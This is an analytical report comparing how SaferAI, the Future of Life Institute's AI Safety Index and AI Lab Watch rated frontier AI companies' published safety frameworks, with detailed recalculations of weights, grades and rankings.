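SaferAI's score for xAI's risk tolerance shows how it rates a passage. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues gave this passage 50% for defining a tolerance in words, because it is specific about misuse but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. The passage also gives no probability.

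The weights are in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet that appears to contain SaferAI's July results. Applied to xAI's December marks, they work as follows:

1. Three equally weighted criteria ask whether the company defines its tolerance in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. xAI's 50%, 0% and 0% average about 17%.
2. This average makes up 80% of the score for risk tolerance. The rest is for how the company arrived at its tolerance, where xAI got nothing. Its score for the topic is 0.8 × 17%, or about 13%.
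3. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, so xAI earns 0.35 × 13%, or about 4.7 points, towards that group.
4. The group is a quarter of the total, which leaves about 1.2 points out of xAI's overall 16%.

The same weights reproduce the December scores for OpenAI and Meta to within a point, so SaferAI seems to have kept them. A perfect score on risk tolerance adds just under nine points to the overall score, so a company could in theory score 91% without addressing it.

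In July, xAI had scored 57% on risk tolerance, far ahead of Meta (24%), OpenAI (16%), Anthropic (7%) and Google DeepMind (3%). Its marks on the three criteria were 90%, 75% and 50%. The later fall may be partly due to the wording of the first criterion, which changed from "most" risks in July to "all" risks in December. Because xAI covered only misuse, this change could explain a drop from 90% to 50%, but it does not explain why xAI lost all its credit for numbers. Stelling and colleagues list several ways xAI weakened its framework between February and August, but those concern outside testing and replacing "would" with "may".

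### Twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues extended the scoring to all twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two more checked everything for consistency. They published more than 100,000 words of quotations, reasons and suggestions, covering all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company that disagrees with a mark can see which sentence it came from.

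| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
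| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic scored higher overall than OpenAI because of governance. It was the only company with something close to a dedicated risk executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to let staff report breaches anonymously, protect them from retaliation, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks. If risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would come first, by 32.2% to 31.6%.

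OpenAI got its best marks, 90% each, for its advisory group, its board's safety committee and its methods for drawing out what a model can do. The advisory group got only 50% for its power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. Readers had made the same complaint about the first version. OpenAI had the lowest mark of all, 10%, for defining how secure its model weights must be.

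In 2024, critics faulted Google DeepMind for not matching its safeguards to dangerous capabilities. By December 2025, it scored highest of the twelve companies for explaining why a given level of security suits a given capability, though its score was only 50%. It scored poorly on governance, partly because it no longer named the three internal councils responsible for decisions and referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

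Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that Google DeepMind weakened between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version defined one AI research threshold as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The third compares it with unspecified "historical rates". Google DeepMind had also promised to update safety cases through red teaming, but in the third version it says that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The company gave no reasons for these changes. It may have learned that some of the old thresholds were badly drawn, but an outsider cannot tell from the new text.

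All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for dangers nobody has yet thought of. OpenAI's first framework included a workstream for this, which SaferAI praised in January 2024, but the later version does not. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and most of what the companies wrote on that subject was about research they hoped to do.

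### Problems with the scores

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place. G42's marks include 90% each for its security thresholds, external audits and risk committee. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally fit SaferAI's criteria, so G42's third place may reflect that help more than the safety of its models.

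The paper also reports a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best mark on every criterion. The overall ceiling is 51%, close to the 53% that beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes from an earlier stage of the ratings. The ceiling is useful because it counts only practices that some company has already put in writing. However, the 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation must be too low, because it equals OpenAI's score and other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria. Meta scored 75% to OpenAI's 50% on stating a risk tolerance in words, and G42 scored 90% to OpenAI's 10% on security thresholds. The overall ceiling should therefore be higher than 51% too.

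This matters because Stelling and colleagues draw conclusions from the gap between the ceiling and the median. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so they think good practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, the gap is only 11 points, so they suggest that good methods may not exist yet. That may still be correct, but the true gap is larger than 11 points, so some companies could also improve their risk analysis by copying others.

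Some of SaferAI's marks are hard to reconcile with its statement that it marks down discretionary language. Four companies share the top mark of 50% for promising to stop development if safeguards fall short. OpenAI earned it by committing to "halt further development" of models that reach its critical thresholds. xAI earned the same mark for saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain cases.

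SaferAI's rating is much more detailed than the British list of 42 practices, but it has the same basic limitation. Stelling and colleagues concede that the criteria measure whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice would work. Naver, for example, got 90% for using Google DeepMind's original testing intervals, regardless of whether they are short enough.

### What can be compared across rounds

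The October 2024 scores are a poor baseline for the 2025 scores. SaferAI changed the scale, the criteria and the documents it read, and several companies changed their frameworks. TIME reports that the more detailed method explains some of the differences. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's nine-point fall, or Google DeepMind's fall of about eight points, came from weaker policies. xAI's rise from zero is easier to interpret, because the company had published almost nothing before releasing a framework.

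The two 2025 rounds used nearly the same method. The overall scores barely changed between them, but the scores for parts of the assessment changed much more. The table combines the December paper with two July score sheets, the one on risk analysis and the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025).

| Company | Identification, July → December | Analysis and evaluation, July → December | Overall, July → December |
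|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% → 26% | 26% → 21% | 35% → 34% |
| OpenAI | 27% → 32% | 34% → 28% | 33% → 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% → 22% | 31% → 21% | 20% → 20% |
| Meta | 33% → 23% | 36% → 27% | 22% → 21% |
| xAI | 5% → 22% | 31% → 21% | 18% → 16% |

xAI's steady total hides a rewritten framework. It lost most of its credit for risk tolerance but gained a good deal for risk identification, where its August text describes in five steps how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the only published risk model in any of the twelve frameworks.

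Meta's scores are more puzzling, because they fell by ten points on identification and nine on analysis, yet Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the assessment. Meta's total fell by only one point, so its marks for treatment and governance must have risen by about as much. If SaferAI produced the July sheets and Meta's text stayed the same, then rereading the same document changed parts of its score by around ten points. On that evidence, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI and Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind are too small to mean much. The 13-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more reliable, especially since it was the same in both rounds.

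SaferAI's scores are also out of date for Anthropic, because they cover version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version, which dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. Stelling and colleagues note the change but did not rescore the company. They contrast it with the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

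### Should AI companies be judged like nuclear operators?

SaferAI's low scores depend on the premise that AI companies should follow risk management principles from other industries, which a company could reject. Campos told Chow that nuclear power, biosafety and aviation have very similar risk management principles despite dealing with very different things, and he wanted AI companies to adopt some of those principles. Stelling and colleagues add that regulators, investors and the public may expect an AI company's framework to offer the same kind of assurance as one from those industries.

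The best argument for borrowing from them is that every company that releases a model has judged the remaining risk acceptable, whether or not it states a limit. If the company has written down a limit, others can dispute it or check whether it has moved. Otherwise, they have to infer it from the safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo published at the University of Oxford in October 2025, credits the companies' frameworks with being agile and suited to frontier models, but also criticises them for leaving unstated how they define risk, the reasons for their thresholds, and how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. International standards have dealt with such questions for decades.

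One objection is that those industries learned from accidents, for example by studying a crash and changing the next aircraft. Stelling and colleagues accept that frontier AI may not allow this, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. They also point out that models, unlike reactors, may gain abilities suddenly or hide them from testers. They conclude that AI companies need to be more proactive than nuclear operators or airlines. These differences are a good reason for strict precautions, but they weaken the case for copying methods that relied on a long record of failures.

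*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that companies' practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. It also argues that most AI standards date from before frontier models and that the science changes too fast to support a stable consensus, so companies would not always find an established rule that fits.

Anthropic's experience supports the second half of that claim. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's preset capability levels turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly came near a threshold, but the tests could not settle whether they had passed it. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Cohere used a similar argument to do less, leaving self-replication out of its framework because it considered the research on it too immature. Uncertain science can justify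 either response, so a company's explanation for a missing number is of little use unless readers also know what the company did instead.

The case for borrowing practices from other industries is much stronger for governance than for measurement. A company does not need to know the probability of a catastrophe to appoint a risk officer, give someone the authority to object to a release, or have auditors check whether staff ran the required tests. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long done these things. Yet nine of the twelve companies scored zero for a risk executive and seven scored zero for internal audit, gaps that scientific uncertainty does not explain.

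Useful numerical limits are harder to set for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest a limit such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company has set one. A company could easily measure how often a fixed set of known attacks succeeds, but attackers keep inventing new ones, so a model could meet the limit at release and fail it a week later. The number would be useful only if the company kept testing with new attacks and said what it would do when the rate rose.

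In the industries SaferAI borrows from, regulators often decide how much risk the public should bear, but SaferAI credits a company for stating its own tolerance. A company could therefore earn full marks for a precise figure that most people would find far too high.

SaferAI has scored only AI companies on these 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational, and nobody knows what a well-run airline or nuclear operator would score if SaferAI read only its published policy. Anthropic's 34% therefore can't be used to compare its precautions with those of a nuclear power station.

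## How did the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch grade the companies?

Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) grade whole companies, unlike SaferAI's 2025 ratings. The 2024 index, the institute's first, gave Anthropic a C, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a D+, Zhipu a D, xAI a D- and Meta an F. It gave three companies' safety frameworks lower grades than the companies themselves, with a D+ for Anthropic's and a D- each for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

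### How the panel graded

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, chose the panel mostly from academia to limit conflicts of interest. Bengio and Russell served alongside the machine learning researchers David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the policy researcher Jessica Newman, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

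The panel worked from evidence sheets covering 42 indicators in six categories. The Future of Life Institute gathered the evidence between May and November 2024, mostly from public sources. It also sent the companies an 85-question survey. xAI and Zhipu answered it, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to documents they had already published. OpenAI declined to take part. Companies that did not engage lost one grade step in the transparency category.

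Each category had its own A to F scale that described what each grade meant, and panellists had to grade companies against those descriptions instead of against each other. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit and draw on their own knowledge. At least four people graded each category. A company's score for a category was the average of its grades after conversion to the American grade-point scale, on which a D- is worth 0.7.

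| Category | Examples of indicators | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | 2.67 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, carbon offsets | 2.83 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| Safety frameworks | Thresholds, mitigations, pauses | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Existential safety strategy | Plans for controlling advanced AI | 1.57 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
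| Governance and accountability | Company structure, whistleblower protection | 2.42 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Transparency and communication | Lobbying, public statements about risk | 1.63 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| **Overall** | | **2.13 (C)** | **1.55 (D+)** | **1.32 (D+)** |

The overall score is the plain average of the six. For Anthropic, that is

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 2.13

Converting the scores back into letters always rounds down. Google DeepMind's 1.55 is closer to a C- (1.7) than to a D+ (1.3), but it counts as a D+. Meta's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-.

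### Why the frameworks got Ds

On the panel's scale, a C meant that a framework would probably protect society from unacceptable risk, and a D meant that it might. The higher grades also required outside oversight. The panellists thought all three frameworks were insufficient but did some good.

The panellists ranked Anthropic's policy first because it was the most comprehensive and gave more guidance on how to carry it out. They also thought Anthropic had done the most about external oversight, though still not enough. They found OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies too thin for an outsider to tell whether they would work. None of the three set out clearly enough when the company would pause. One panellist wanted events outside the company and expert opinion to count as triggers for a pause, and another wanted clearer thresholds and a more precise definition of catastrophe.

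The evidence sheet summarises and compares the three frameworks in about four pages, with links to the originals. Two of its headings, adherence and assurance, are categories in Alaga and colleagues' rubric. Google DeepMind's entry under adherence is "No relevant information", which helps explain the D-. The sheet quotes only the cybersecurity scale from OpenAI's four risk scales, and only the security half of Google DeepMind's list of measures. A panellist who relied on the sheet alone would have missed OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons. Evidence collection ended on 27 November and the index came out on 11 December, so panellists had at most two weeks to grade six companies.

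The grades for companies without a published framework reveal a flaw in the scale. An F was for a company that had no plan to write a framework, or whose framework could not prevent unacceptable risk. But a D also covered frameworks still in development, and Meta, xAI and Zhipu had all promised in Seoul to write one. Each scored 0.35. Since the lowest grade above an F is worth 0.7, at least half the graders must have given each company an F, and at least one must have given something higher. Read literally, the scale allowed a company that had published nothing to get a D, worth 1.0, which is more than OpenAI (0.90) or Google DeepMind (0.80) got for a published framework. Readers can therefore infer little from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's D- grades about how much better a weak framework is than none.

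### What else went into the overall grade

The framework counts for one sixth of the total. Without it, Anthropic would have scored 2.22, Google DeepMind 1.70 and OpenAI 1.40, so the order would have been the same.

Google DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI even though the panel scored OpenAI's framework slightly higher. Google DeepMind's lead across the six categories adds up to 1.39 points, and 0.82 of those come from current harms. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.82 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.63. In a test by the company Scale, attackers got 8 violations out of Gemini and 67 out of GPT-4o. These results are useful for judging the products, but a company could improve them without changing its framework. OpenAI's results also come from an older model than o1-preview, which the evidence sheets name as its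 flagship.

The current harms category also included evidence even less related to catastrophic risk, such as watermarks, the use of customers' conversations for training, and the gas turbines that power xAI's data centre.

Zhipu had no published framework, but its overall score of 1.11 was only 0.21 below OpenAI's, mainly because it scored 2.17 for transparency and OpenAI scored 0.88. The Future of Life Institute had planned a bonus for smaller companies but dropped it for simplicity, and reports that the bonus would not have changed the ranking. That is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, according to the panel's instructions. If it was a third of a point, according to the index's description of the grading process, Zhipu would have scored 1.44 and overtaken OpenAI.

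### The editions since 2024

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Companies | Panellists | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 1.55 (D+) | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Summer 2025 | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.76 (C-) | 7 | 6 | 33 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | 8 | 8 | 35 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 9 | 7 | 37 |

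Only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell served on all four panels. Bengio and Kasirzadeh left after the first, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT served on both 2025 panels. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in winter 2025, and Robert Trager joined in summer 2026.

The big jump came between December 2024 and summer 2025, when the indicators also changed most. The Future of Life Institute dropped carbon offsets and cut its survey to 34 questions. OpenAI gained 0.78 points overall, and at least 0.35 of that came from one category, where it went from a D- for transparency to a B for information sharing. According to the institute, OpenAI had by then published its whistleblowing policy and answered the survey in full. But the institute had also moved lobbying, which had counted against OpenAI in that category, to governance, so it's impossible to tell from the index how much of the gain came from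 better conduct.

The framework grades rose too. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C and Google DeepMind a D+. In winter, all three got a C+. Both editions used SaferAI's four groups of criteria as indicators. The summer evidence included ready-made percentages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), for example, lists 48% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI and 16% for Google DeepMind. In winter, the institute left all the scoring to its own panel. Google DeepMind's grade rose to match the other two, although SaferAI gave its framework the same overall score in both of its own 2025 rounds.

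Anthropic's governance grade shows most clearly why comparing grades across editions can mislead. It fell from an A- in summer 2025 to a B- that winter, yet the Future of Life Institute lists governance among the areas where Anthropic had improved, because the company had shared more about its whistleblower policy. Between the two editions, two people had joined the panel and lobbying had moved back out of the governance category. Anthropic had been relatively supportive of AI legislation, so removing lobbying probably lowered its grade. These changes seem more likely to explain the fall than any decline at Anthropic.

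In summer 2026 Anthropic led every category except risk assessment, where OpenAI came first. The Future of Life Institute reports that the panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause, but the top three companies' overall scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. Pause pledges are one part of one category, so even seriously weakening them has little effect on a company's overall score.

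### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, on his own and without funding. He listed actions that AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks, then gave each company credit for the ones that public information showed it was taking. The original categories included deployment, training, risk assessment, security, internal governance and alignment research. Some early readers objected that the scorecard focused mostly on AI systems escaping human control and gave too little weight to misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

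Stein-Perlman replaced this version in May 2025. He explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he had redone the content from scratch, so the 2024 scores are not a baseline for the new ones. He weighted the new scorecard's seven categories, and the criteria within them, by how important he thought they were at the time. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17% (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

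The index ranked the last two in the opposite order that same month. Stein-Perlman's ranking also differs from his view of the frameworks a year earlier, when he called Google DeepMind's text weak and unambitious. Google DeepMind did much better in planning, for example. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and for safety turning out to be hard, and he gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. No company got more than 5% for preparing to protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers.

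Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it over. For the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute used his list of the companies' safety research and added newer papers, so the two scorecards are not entirely independent.

### How exact are the scores?

The main objection to both scorecards is that they turn personal judgements into numbers that look like measurements. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, writing that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw AI Lab Watch mostly as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Nobody answered another commenter who asked what a score of 37% or 100% meant.

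The Future of Life Institute defends the grades by citing the reviewers' expertise. Its press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), quotes Tegmark as saying that the reviewers have decades of combined experience and "we should pay close attention to what they say". The written scales also gave panellists a common standard, and the institute deliberately let them weigh the indicators themselves so that they could emphasise what they thought most critical. These are good reasons to take the grades seriously, but they do not show that a difference of a few hundredths is meaningful.

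Readers can't judge that without knowing how far the panellists disagreed, and none of the four editions gives a spread of grades. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". This is a fair reason to withhold names, since an academic may not want to be known for failing a particular company, but a weaker reason to withhold the highest and lowest grade in each category, which the institute could publish without naming the panellists.

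The overall scores are uncertain because a single grader can shift them. In winter 2025 the panel had eight members, and each category needed at least three graders. If one grader changed one grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would move by between 1/(8 × 6) and 1/(3 × 6), or about 0.02 to 0.06. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between winter 2025 and summer 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. One or two slightly stricter panellists could have caused the whole drop.

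The gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework scores is just as fragile. If four people graded that category, a gap of 0.10 is 0.4 points in total, the difference between a single D+ and a single C-. Google DeepMind's overall lead of 0.23 over OpenAI that year is harder to judge. Suppose four people graded each category and their marks typically varied by one letter. The standard error would then be 1/√4 = 0.5 for a category score and, if the errors in different categories were independent, 0.5/√6, or about 0.2, for the overall score. Chance could then easily produce a lead of 0.23.

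Comparisons between companies within one edition are safer than this suggests, because a harsh panellist who graded every company would lower all their scores together. Comparisons between editions lack this safeguard because the panel changed each time. The overall level of the grades may also reflect who chose the panel. The Future of Life Institute guarded against ties to industry, but it had itself called for a pause in training large models in 2023, and a panel chosen by an organisation less worried about AI might well have given every company higher grades.

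Anthropic's first place does not depend on any of the small differences. It outscored OpenAI and Google DeepMind in all six categories in 2024, and it has had the highest overall score in every edition since, by at least 0.36.

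## Where did the verdicts disagree, and why?

Every 2024 rating that ranked all three companies put Anthropic first, but the reviewers disagreed about second place and about whose policy text was better. The table compares the ratings, with two rows for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) because its company grades and framework grades produce different rankings. Only Anthropic's text changed during the year, so the table specifies a version only for Anthropic.

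| Review (2024) | What it judged | Anthropic version | Type of criteria | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, January | Text (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 1.0 | Risk management, including governance | No order; lists five advantages for OpenAI |
| Anderson-Samways and colleagues, March | Text (Anthropic) | 1.0 | Seven essential practices | No order |
| Stein-Perlman, May | Text (all three) | 1.0 | Own judgement of the commitments | Anthropic ahead of OpenAI; Google DeepMind "weak" |
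| Mowshowitz, June | Text (all three) | 1.0 | Own judgement of thresholds and rules | No full order; Google DeepMind weak |
| Titus | Text (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 1.0 | Nine criteria | No order |
| METR, August and November | Text (all three) | 1.0, then 2.0 | Eight shared themes | No order |
| SaferAI, October | Companies' public documents | 1.0 | Three groups, without governance | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
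| Future of Life Institute, overall | Company | 2.0 | 42 indicators | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Text | 2.0 | Eight of the 42 indicators | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |

### The common ground

Anthropic's lead was large in both 2024 ratings. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported its SaferAI score as 2.2 out of 5; the runner-up had about 1.4. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic beat OpenAI and Google DeepMind in every category, so no weighting of the categories could have put either ahead. In summer 2026 the institute still ranked Anthropic first overall and for its framework, which got a B-, compared with a C+ for OpenAI's and a C for Google DeepMind's.

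The reviewers also agreed that even the top scorer was not good enough. SaferAI reserves "strong" for scores above 4, and the index gave Anthropic a C. They agreed that one of the main gaps was in stating how much risk a company accepts. All the companies did worst on this, according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*. Titus found no such statement in Anthropic's or OpenAI's text, and one of the index's panellists asked for standards for acceptable risk.

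### Who came second?

Google DeepMind usually comes second when a reviewer looks at the whole company, and OpenAI when a reviewer looks only at the framework.

| Rating | What it judged | Ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | Public documents | Google DeepMind | Slight lead |
| Index, December 2024, overall | Company | Google DeepMind | 1.55 to 1.32 |
| Index, December 2024, frameworks | Text | OpenAI | 0.90 to 0.80 |
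| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Company | Google DeepMind | 21% to 17% |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Text | OpenAI | 33% to 20% |
| Index, summer 2025, overall | Company | OpenAI | 2.10 to 1.76 |

The 2024 index shows the split within a single review. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by a total of 1.49 points across the five categories other than frameworks, or 0.298 per category, and trailed by 0.10 on frameworks. If frameworks have weight *s* and the other five categories share the rest equally, the two companies tie when

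0.10*s* = 0.298(1 − *s*), so *s* ≈ 0.75

OpenAI would have taken second place only if frameworks had counted for three quarters of the grade instead of one sixth. Its refusal to answer the survey doesn't explain the result either, because the penalty was one grade step in one category, worth at most 0.07 points overall, and the gap was 0.23 points.

The last row of the table is an exception. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind both overall and on frameworks. Much of Google DeepMind's 2024 lead had come from product benchmarks in the current harms category. By summer 2025, OpenAI had a B in that category and Google DeepMind had a C+. A company's overall verdict can therefore change when the models and tests change, even if no framework has changed.

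### Was OpenAI's text better than Anthropic's?

The disagreement between Wasil and Stein-Perlman is harder to explain because both judged the text of the same versions. They weighed different things, such as clarity and internal use, but their sharpest exchange was over Anthropic's missing definition of ASL-4.

Wasil in effect scored the gap as zero, while Stein-Perlman treated it as unknown and preferred that to OpenAI's thresholds. Both positions are defensible, because an unknown threshold is better than a bad one only if the company is likely to write a good one.

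Whether a threshold is too high is partly a question of values. SaferAI describes a conversation its staff had often encountered. One person thinks Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are too weak because a certain scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% with those safeguards and finds this acceptable, because holding back has risks too. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected 50,000 deaths. The two could agree on that number and on the meaning of every clause in the policy, and still reach opposite verdicts. Neither more tests of the model nor a stated risk tolerance would settle the disagreement, but a stated tolerance would at least let readers see what it was about.

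### Did SaferAI change its mind?

In January 2024, SaferAI listed ways in which OpenAI's framework improved on Anthropic's. In October, it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI third. The documents suggest a less dramatic explanation than a reversal.

SaferAI wrote the January list to send to OpenAI for feedback. It listed OpenAI's advantages and suggested improvements, several of which were to copy Anthropic. It had no matching list of Anthropic's advantages and gave no overall verdict, so it was not a ranking.

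Both reviews used the first version of Anthropic's policy, so a new version can't explain the change. SaferAI noted after publishing the ratings that it had not yet taken Anthropic's update into account.

SaferAI did change what it counted. The October ratings drew on research papers and other public documents as well as frameworks, and they left out internal governance. SaferAI explained that governance affects everything else it was scoring, so adding it might count the same strengths twice. Two of OpenAI's five advantages in January concerned governance. One was its safety drills, dedicated team and decision-making structure, and the other was the board's power to overrule the chief executive. Neither could directly raise OpenAI's rating in October.

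The explanation that OpenAI lost its lead because governance was left out is an inference, and it has two problems. First, OpenAI's other three advantages (its testing interval, its search for unknown risks and its forecasting) fit at least roughly within the October criteria. Second, Anthropic scored higher on governance in later ratings. SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) made governance a fourth group, and the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from the same series as the ones that appear to hold SaferAI's July results, gives Anthropic 48% and OpenAI 38%. OpenAI was ahead on one part, advisory and challenge functions, by 53% to 35%. SaferAI had praised OpenAI's advisory group in January, so it seems to have kept that part of its opinion. However, both companies had rewritten their frameworks by then, so the 2025 marks can't show how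 SaferAI would have scored governance in 2024.

The wider evidence base may have helped Anthropic, which had published a lot of safety research, but that is also an inference. SaferAI did not mention the January list in its post about the ratings. The two verdicts probably differ because SaferAI was answering a different question each time, and there is little sign that it came to think worse of OpenAI's text.

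### How far must the weights move?

SaferAI's December 2025 scores show how much a close ranking can depend on weights. They can't explain the October 2024 order, because SaferAI was rating later frameworks by different criteria. Anthropic led OpenAI by 34% to 33%, with each of the four groups of criteria weighted at 25%. The last column below gives the weight for each group at which the two companies would tie if the other three groups split the remaining weight equally.

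| Group | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI | Weight for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | +14 points | 19% |
| Treatment | +3 | None |
| Analysis and evaluation | −7 | 34% |
| Identification | −6 | 36% |

For governance with weight *g*, the calculation is

14*g* + (3 − 7 − 6)(1 − *g*)/3 = 0, so *g* ≈ 0.19

OpenAI comes first if governance counts for less than 19% of the total score, and leads by about 3.3 points if governance is excluded. Changing only the weight of treatment can't put OpenAI ahead, because Anthropic scores higher on treatment and slightly higher on the average of the other three categories.

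The smallest change in weights that would erase Anthropic's 1-point lead over OpenAI is a shift of 4.8 percentage points from governance, where Anthropic has its largest lead (14 points), to analysis, where OpenAI has its largest (7 points). Each percentage point shifted reduces Anthropic's overall lead by 0.21 points, or (14 + 7) / 100. Governance would then count for about 20% and analysis for about 30%, which is no less reasonable than 25% each. SaferAI calls risk tolerance and analysis the most important part of its approach.

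The ranking was somewhat more robust in July 2025, when Anthropic led by 2 points and the same exchange would have needed about 11 percentage points. All these figures are approximate because the published scores are whole numbers.

No set of weights could have put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic in December. It scored below OpenAI in all four groups and below Anthropic in every group except analysis, where the two tied. Anyone who wants Google DeepMind ranked higher has to dispute the marks themselves or the decision to score only the text.

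### Candour or weakness?

Stein-Perlman took Google DeepMind's frequent use of "aim" as a sign of weakness. The company replied that it wanted to try the framework out before making firm commitments. The 2024 index panel partly shared both views. It gave the framework a D-, but in the governance category its reviewers cited Google DeepMind's commitment to safety frameworks as a meaningful step. These judgments are compatible, since a weak framework can still be better than none.

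Stelling and colleagues write that cautious wording may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain, but that it limits what outsiders can check in advance. They think current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a means of holding it to account, which suggests a way to separate the two readings. Google DeepMind's wording fairly described a first attempt, so its framework was candid as a working document, but it was a weak promise because a company can miss an aim without breaking a commitment.

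If the candid reading is right, and the wording was cautious because the framework was untested, later versions should be firmer. By December 2025 Google DeepMind had done something about its main gap, the link between safeguards and capabilities, but elsewhere it had moved from firm wording to "may". Inexperience can explain why the first version was cautious, but not easily why parts of the third were more so.

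### What should silence count for?

A reviewer also has to decide how to treat a practice that a company doesn't mention. SaferAI's 2025 scale gives it 0%, as Semafor reported. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 index was more lenient. It left out precautions when it lacked conclusive evidence that companies differed on them, and it let panellists use their own knowledge.

The July 2025 marks for decision-making show how much this choice can matter.

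| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| A risk committee of managers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| **Average, silence counted as zero** | **44%** | **28%** | **13%** |
| **Average, silence left out** | **58%** | **37%** | **50%** |

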